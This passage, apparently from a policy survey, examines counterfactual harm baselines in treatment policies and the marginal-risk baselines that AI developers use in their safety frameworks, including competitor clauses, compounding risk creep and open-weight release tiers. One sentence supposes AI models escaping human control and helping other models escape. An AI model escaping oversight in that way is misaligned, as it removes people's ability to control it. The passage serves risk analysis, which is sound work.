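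where Y(a) is the immediate outcome of taking action a. The reference can be one fixed action, such as medication instead of surgery, or whatever a reference policy would do in that state. The method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then trains a policy on the adjusted data. In an illustration with four patients and two decisions each, always operating gives the highest total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Operating only at the first decision gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

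The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result. It also needs an assumption about how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related. If both follow normal distributions with averages r and r′, standard deviations σ and σ′, and correlation ρ, then

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose action a is better on average by one standard deviation. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and about 1% if it is 0.9. The records can't reveal ρ, because they never show both outcomes for the same person, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

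They tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over five years. The policy chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The table gives the results with ρ set to 0.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments recorded in the data | 3.35 | 38% |
| Random choice | 3.36 | 34% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
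| Trained with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Trained with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8% |
| Trained with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

With a β of 5, the harm rate fell by 70% and the average outcome by 16%. With a penalty, harm rates stayed between 6.5% and 13% when ρ was 0.5 or 1. But the reported harm rates for the other three policies are identical at every ρ, even though they should depend on ρ under the formula. The results therefore don't show how much the advantage depends on the assumed correlation.

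The comparison also restarts at each step from the state the policy has left the patient in, and it counts only the immediate outcome. If an earlier choice left the patient too weak for any treatment to help, the comparison counts no harm at later steps. Stepwise inaction baselines have the same gap. The harm rate also counts slight and severe harms equally, though Li and colleagues describe a version that weights each harm by its size.

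### Estimating what standard care would have done

Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, avoid assuming a correlation by using a cautious estimate of the baseline. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best option by trying one at a time, and keeps to options that its model predicts will satisfy a safety constraint. Here the constraint is that the result must not be worse than standard care would have given by more than a tolerance ω. Nobody observes what standard care would have given, so the method replaces it with an upper limit:

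1. Train a model to predict results under standard care, using part of the existing data.
2. Use the rest of the data to measure how far actual results exceed the predictions.
3. Add to each new prediction a margin large enough to cover the excess in all but a fraction ε of cases.

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and 99% of past results exceeded their predictions by at most 6. The upper limit for standard care is then 16 points, so with a tolerance of 2, a new drug passes if it lowers the patient's pressure by at least 14. To keep violations to 5% of cases, a search must target about 4%, because the upper limit will be too low in up to 1%.

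The guarantee requires past and new cases to be comparable, if necessary after reweighting. For example, if the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the older patients in the data must get more weight. In tests on synthetic data, the guarantee failed when the weights were wrong or when the method ignored a sudden change in the population.

Avery and colleagues also tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where they could calculate the true baseline, and on film ratings, where the aim was to recommend less popular films without lowering users' ratings much below those they gave to popular ones. The method kept violations below the permitted 10% in both tests, while an unconstrained search far exceeded that limit. Most of the violations the method flagged were false alarms. With a low tolerance or noisy data, it often went back to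 standard care.

This caution is greatest when outcomes are all-or-nothing. If half of patients survive without treatment and nothing is known about who they are, the upper limit for every patient is survival. The method would then count every death under treatment A or B as a possible violation, so it would not reveal that A harms nobody. These deaths are 20% of patients for each treatment, which is also Kallus's upper limit. The method also limits only how often violations occur, which Avery and colleagues warn is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

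## Marginal risk: the world without the new AI model

The marginal risk of an AI model is the risk that exists with the model minus the risk that would exist without it. This applies the counterfactual comparison from the philosophy of harm to society instead of one person. The reference is the world without the new model, and the budget is the increase in risk that its developer considers acceptable. Absolute risk is the total risk, whoever causes it.

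Developers use marginal risk because much of what a model can explain is already public. If library books already describe how a pathogen spreads, a model that refuses to describe it protects nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), of the research organization GovAI, note that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for their absolute probability to be quantified well. A developer can more easily give one group of volunteers a model and another group a search engine, and see which gets further with a task.

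### A rule from transport

European transport regulation has an older rule of this kind called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. "Globally" refers to total risk, so a new metro line may have more door accidents if it has correspondingly fewer collisions.

The rule works because the reference is stable and has been measured. Existing metro lines do the same job as the new one, and years of accident records show how many passengers they injure. An operator can't lower the standard by running a dangerous line, because the reference is the state of the art rather than the worst line in service. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

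GAMAB also allows no increase in risk. Each new system must be at least as safe as the one before, so the tenth is at least as safe as the first, even though the reference changes each time. If the budget allows even a small increase for each new system, those increases can add up.

Organizations that replace an existing process with AI often have no such records. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) observes that the true outcomes may be unknown, slow to appear or expensive to collect, especially for old processes that people consider safe by convention. A comparison can then show that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces, but not that either is safe.

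### Before and after AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates two baselines that developers tend to confuse. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen without AI, 5% with the models already on the market and 6% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is five percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and one point against the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the total risk added by AI, while the second measures only the risk added by this release.

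The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, every model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if developers may release any model that adds at most 10% to the risk that existed just before, and each new model uses the whole allowance, the total risk grows by 10% with every release.

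| Release | Increase over the previous level | Total risk (original level = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.21 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61 |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.59 |

If each release adds 10% to the risk, then after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times the original, even though every release passed. With a fixed baseline and the same budget, the second release would have failed. Six companies that each released three such models in one year would multiply the risk by 5.6. Repeatedly resetting the reference model during fine-tuning has the same compounding effect.

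The total risk grows this fast only if nothing else reduces it. Better software security or screening of DNA orders might offset some of the increase, but a developer who measures only the risk added by the latest release wouldn't know. The workshop paper therefore recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that determine risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it is unacceptably high. Developers can't put off these preparations until a release fails the test, because every release might pass.

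### Competitors as the reference

The post-AI baseline matters most when it includes a competitor's model with weak safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks that explain how they will handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

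| Framework | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own, under certain conditions |
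| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Google may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophic scenario would occur without this particular model | The model is "critical" only if the scenario would not |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information already available, including open-weight models | The assessment considers what the model adds to them |
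| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model must add materially to them to cross a threshold |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions for weakening safeguards in response to another developer's actions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

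None of the six frameworks requires evidence that the competitor's model is safe. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses, the reference is relevant because it is dangerous. In February 2025, Google's framework allowed comparison with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September, its example referred only to models with weaker security, so the reference no longer had to meet that condition.

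Meta's test has a different problem when two companies release equally dangerous models. A terrorist could use either one for the same attack, so neither is necessary for it, and the test, read literally, classes neither as critical. This is the preemption problem from the philosophy of harm. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that Microsoft's framework compares a model with what is already available, which makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

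### The case for a moving baseline

A fixed baseline can create work for a careful developer without protecting anyone. If a capable model without safeguards is free to download, a company that spends months on safeguards for a similar model may only send dangerous users to the free one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the six companies in the table, compares the two approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper describes a fixed historical standard as consistent and clear, but warns that it could handicap developers whose competitors take fewer precautions. A fixed standard also doesn't reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI. A marginal standard does, but it can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases compound, and an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous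 model.

The Forum leaves the question open. It mentions one option, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to do the same. That would be close to GAMAB, but without accident records to show how safe the current standards are.

Established risk management practice favors a fixed standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that organizations normally set criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and then judge risks against them. A post-AI baseline departs from this practice because each release changes the standard for the next.

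### When weaker safeguards add to the risk

The argument for matching a careless competitor depends on total risk staying about the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to hold: bad actors must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse an AI model. Company A's safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and its competitor B's stop 90%. If everyone uses B, 100 attempts succeed, and weakening A's safeguards changes little. But suppose 600 people stay with A because they know it better. Then 6 attempts succeed at A and 40 at B, for a total of 46. If A weakens its safeguards so that they stop 91% of attempts, which is still more than B's stop, 54 succeed at A and the total rises to 94.

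OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid this change if OpenAI could predict the result. To predict it, OpenAI would need to know how many bad actors use each model, how capable B's model is and how well B's safeguards work. Companies find it hard to determine even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and their public statements may be incomplete or exaggerated. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to underrate a rival's precautions.

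Using two models together can be more harmful than using either alone, because they may have complementary strengths. Accidents are also a problem, because they depend on how many people use a model, not on which model a bad actor chooses. If a second chatbot begins giving dangerous medical advice, more people receive such advice, whatever the first one does. Similarly, if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. That chance could be higher if an escaped model helped others escape.

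Even when companies measure their marginal risk correctly, each can use the risks others create to excuse its own. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept for this reason. It describes a hypothetical virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this acceptable. Biologists sometimes reason in marginal terms. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working on a virus that several already hold may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

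One comment on *marginal risk is bs* suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disputes this with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the total risk is 99.2%. Without any one of the developers it would be 96%, so each can truthfully put its marginal risk at 3.2 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to only 9.6 points, which leaves about 90 points that no developer counts. If the other two had only a 10% chance each, the same developer's marginal risk would be 65 points. A developer can therefore look safer because its competitors are more dangerous.

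Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems hold every owner liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor might be in a worse position, since it would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

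### The rules in 2026

Anthropic's policy has changed the most on this question. Its first version, from September 2023, excluded other companies' models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. An October 2024 update introduced the broader competitor clause.

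In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, explains that the old policy committed the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. Anthropic now calls this a collective action problem, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. So the company separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the recommendations alone.

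The new policy uses both kinds of baseline. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The comparison is with what a well-funded team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. When deciding whether to proceed, however, Anthropic may take competitors' current models into account. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish:

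- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must all approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. A post-AI comparison alone would leave out this total risk.

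Anthropic's policy includes two commitments to delay that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and one such competitor is careless. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

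According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 account, Anthropic promised in its policy to keep its safeguards more conservative than those of the developer that triggered the competitor clause. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't include this promise, but it commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing protections against known types of biological and chemical weapons.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic says that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI researchers worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

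In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified its Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

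A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also calls for laws that would require risk assessments and audits and would limit the pace of development. Laws that applied to every developer would make competitor clauses less necessary.

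Amodei also applies a marginal argument to Anthropic itself. He says its founders hoped to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. Against that baseline, Anthropic's marginal risk could be negative, because its example might lead others to take more care. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and its success also speeds up its competitors, a tension that Amodei acknowledges.

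### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case for a moving baseline because a developer can't take the parameters back once people have them. Such a model stays in the baseline permanently, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and so lower the post-AI baseline again.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models. The Chinese organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published it in November 2026. A model that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds little risk. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Models that match the best closed ones need standardized tests, and those well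 below need only lighter checks.

Comparing capabilities alone would understate an open model's risk, because a closed model's developer can monitor users and block accounts. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards with a little further training, then share the altered version. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights, and to set danger thresholds lower than for closed models. Failures can also be correlated, because applications that rely on the same open model share its flaws. Each application's operator then has to install any fix.

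The tiers shift as the best closed models improve. A model that needs intensive testing today could qualify for lighter checks once closed models are far ahead, even though it would be no less capable. This is reasonable if society's defences have improved in the meantime, and Tse and colleagues include such resilience in their thresholds. They also warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

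Their framework also has limits that don't depend on a comparison. A developer must suspend or postpone a release that crosses a "red line", such as one for biological threats. For risks below the red lines but too high for unrestricted release, they suggest releasing in stages. For example, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after safety evaluations.

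### Safe reference models in the EU code

Williams and colleagues find it unclear how far European law allows comparisons with competitors. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, appears to allow a company to consider open models when deciding how well to secure its own, since there is little point in guarding parameters against theft if anyone can download a more capable model. It is less clear whether a company may make such comparisons when choosing safety measures.

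The code does, however, set conditions for a reference. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* with regard to a particular systemic risk, and can then skip some requirements, such as evaluation by independent outside experts. A model qualifies as a safe reference only if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment and mitigation process and its risks were found acceptable.
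2. The company has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk.

A competitor clause lets a company point to a dangerous model, but the code disqualifies any reference model that the company has reason to think is unacceptably dangerous. The code also requires the company to have insight into the reference model, which excludes most competitors' closed models, so the reference will usually be one of the company's own. Drift is harder too, because a newer model must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference. The code is weakest in its exception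 for older models, which can qualify without that assessment if they were on the market before the chapter appeared. The only basis for calling such a model safe may be that the company has no reason to doubt it.
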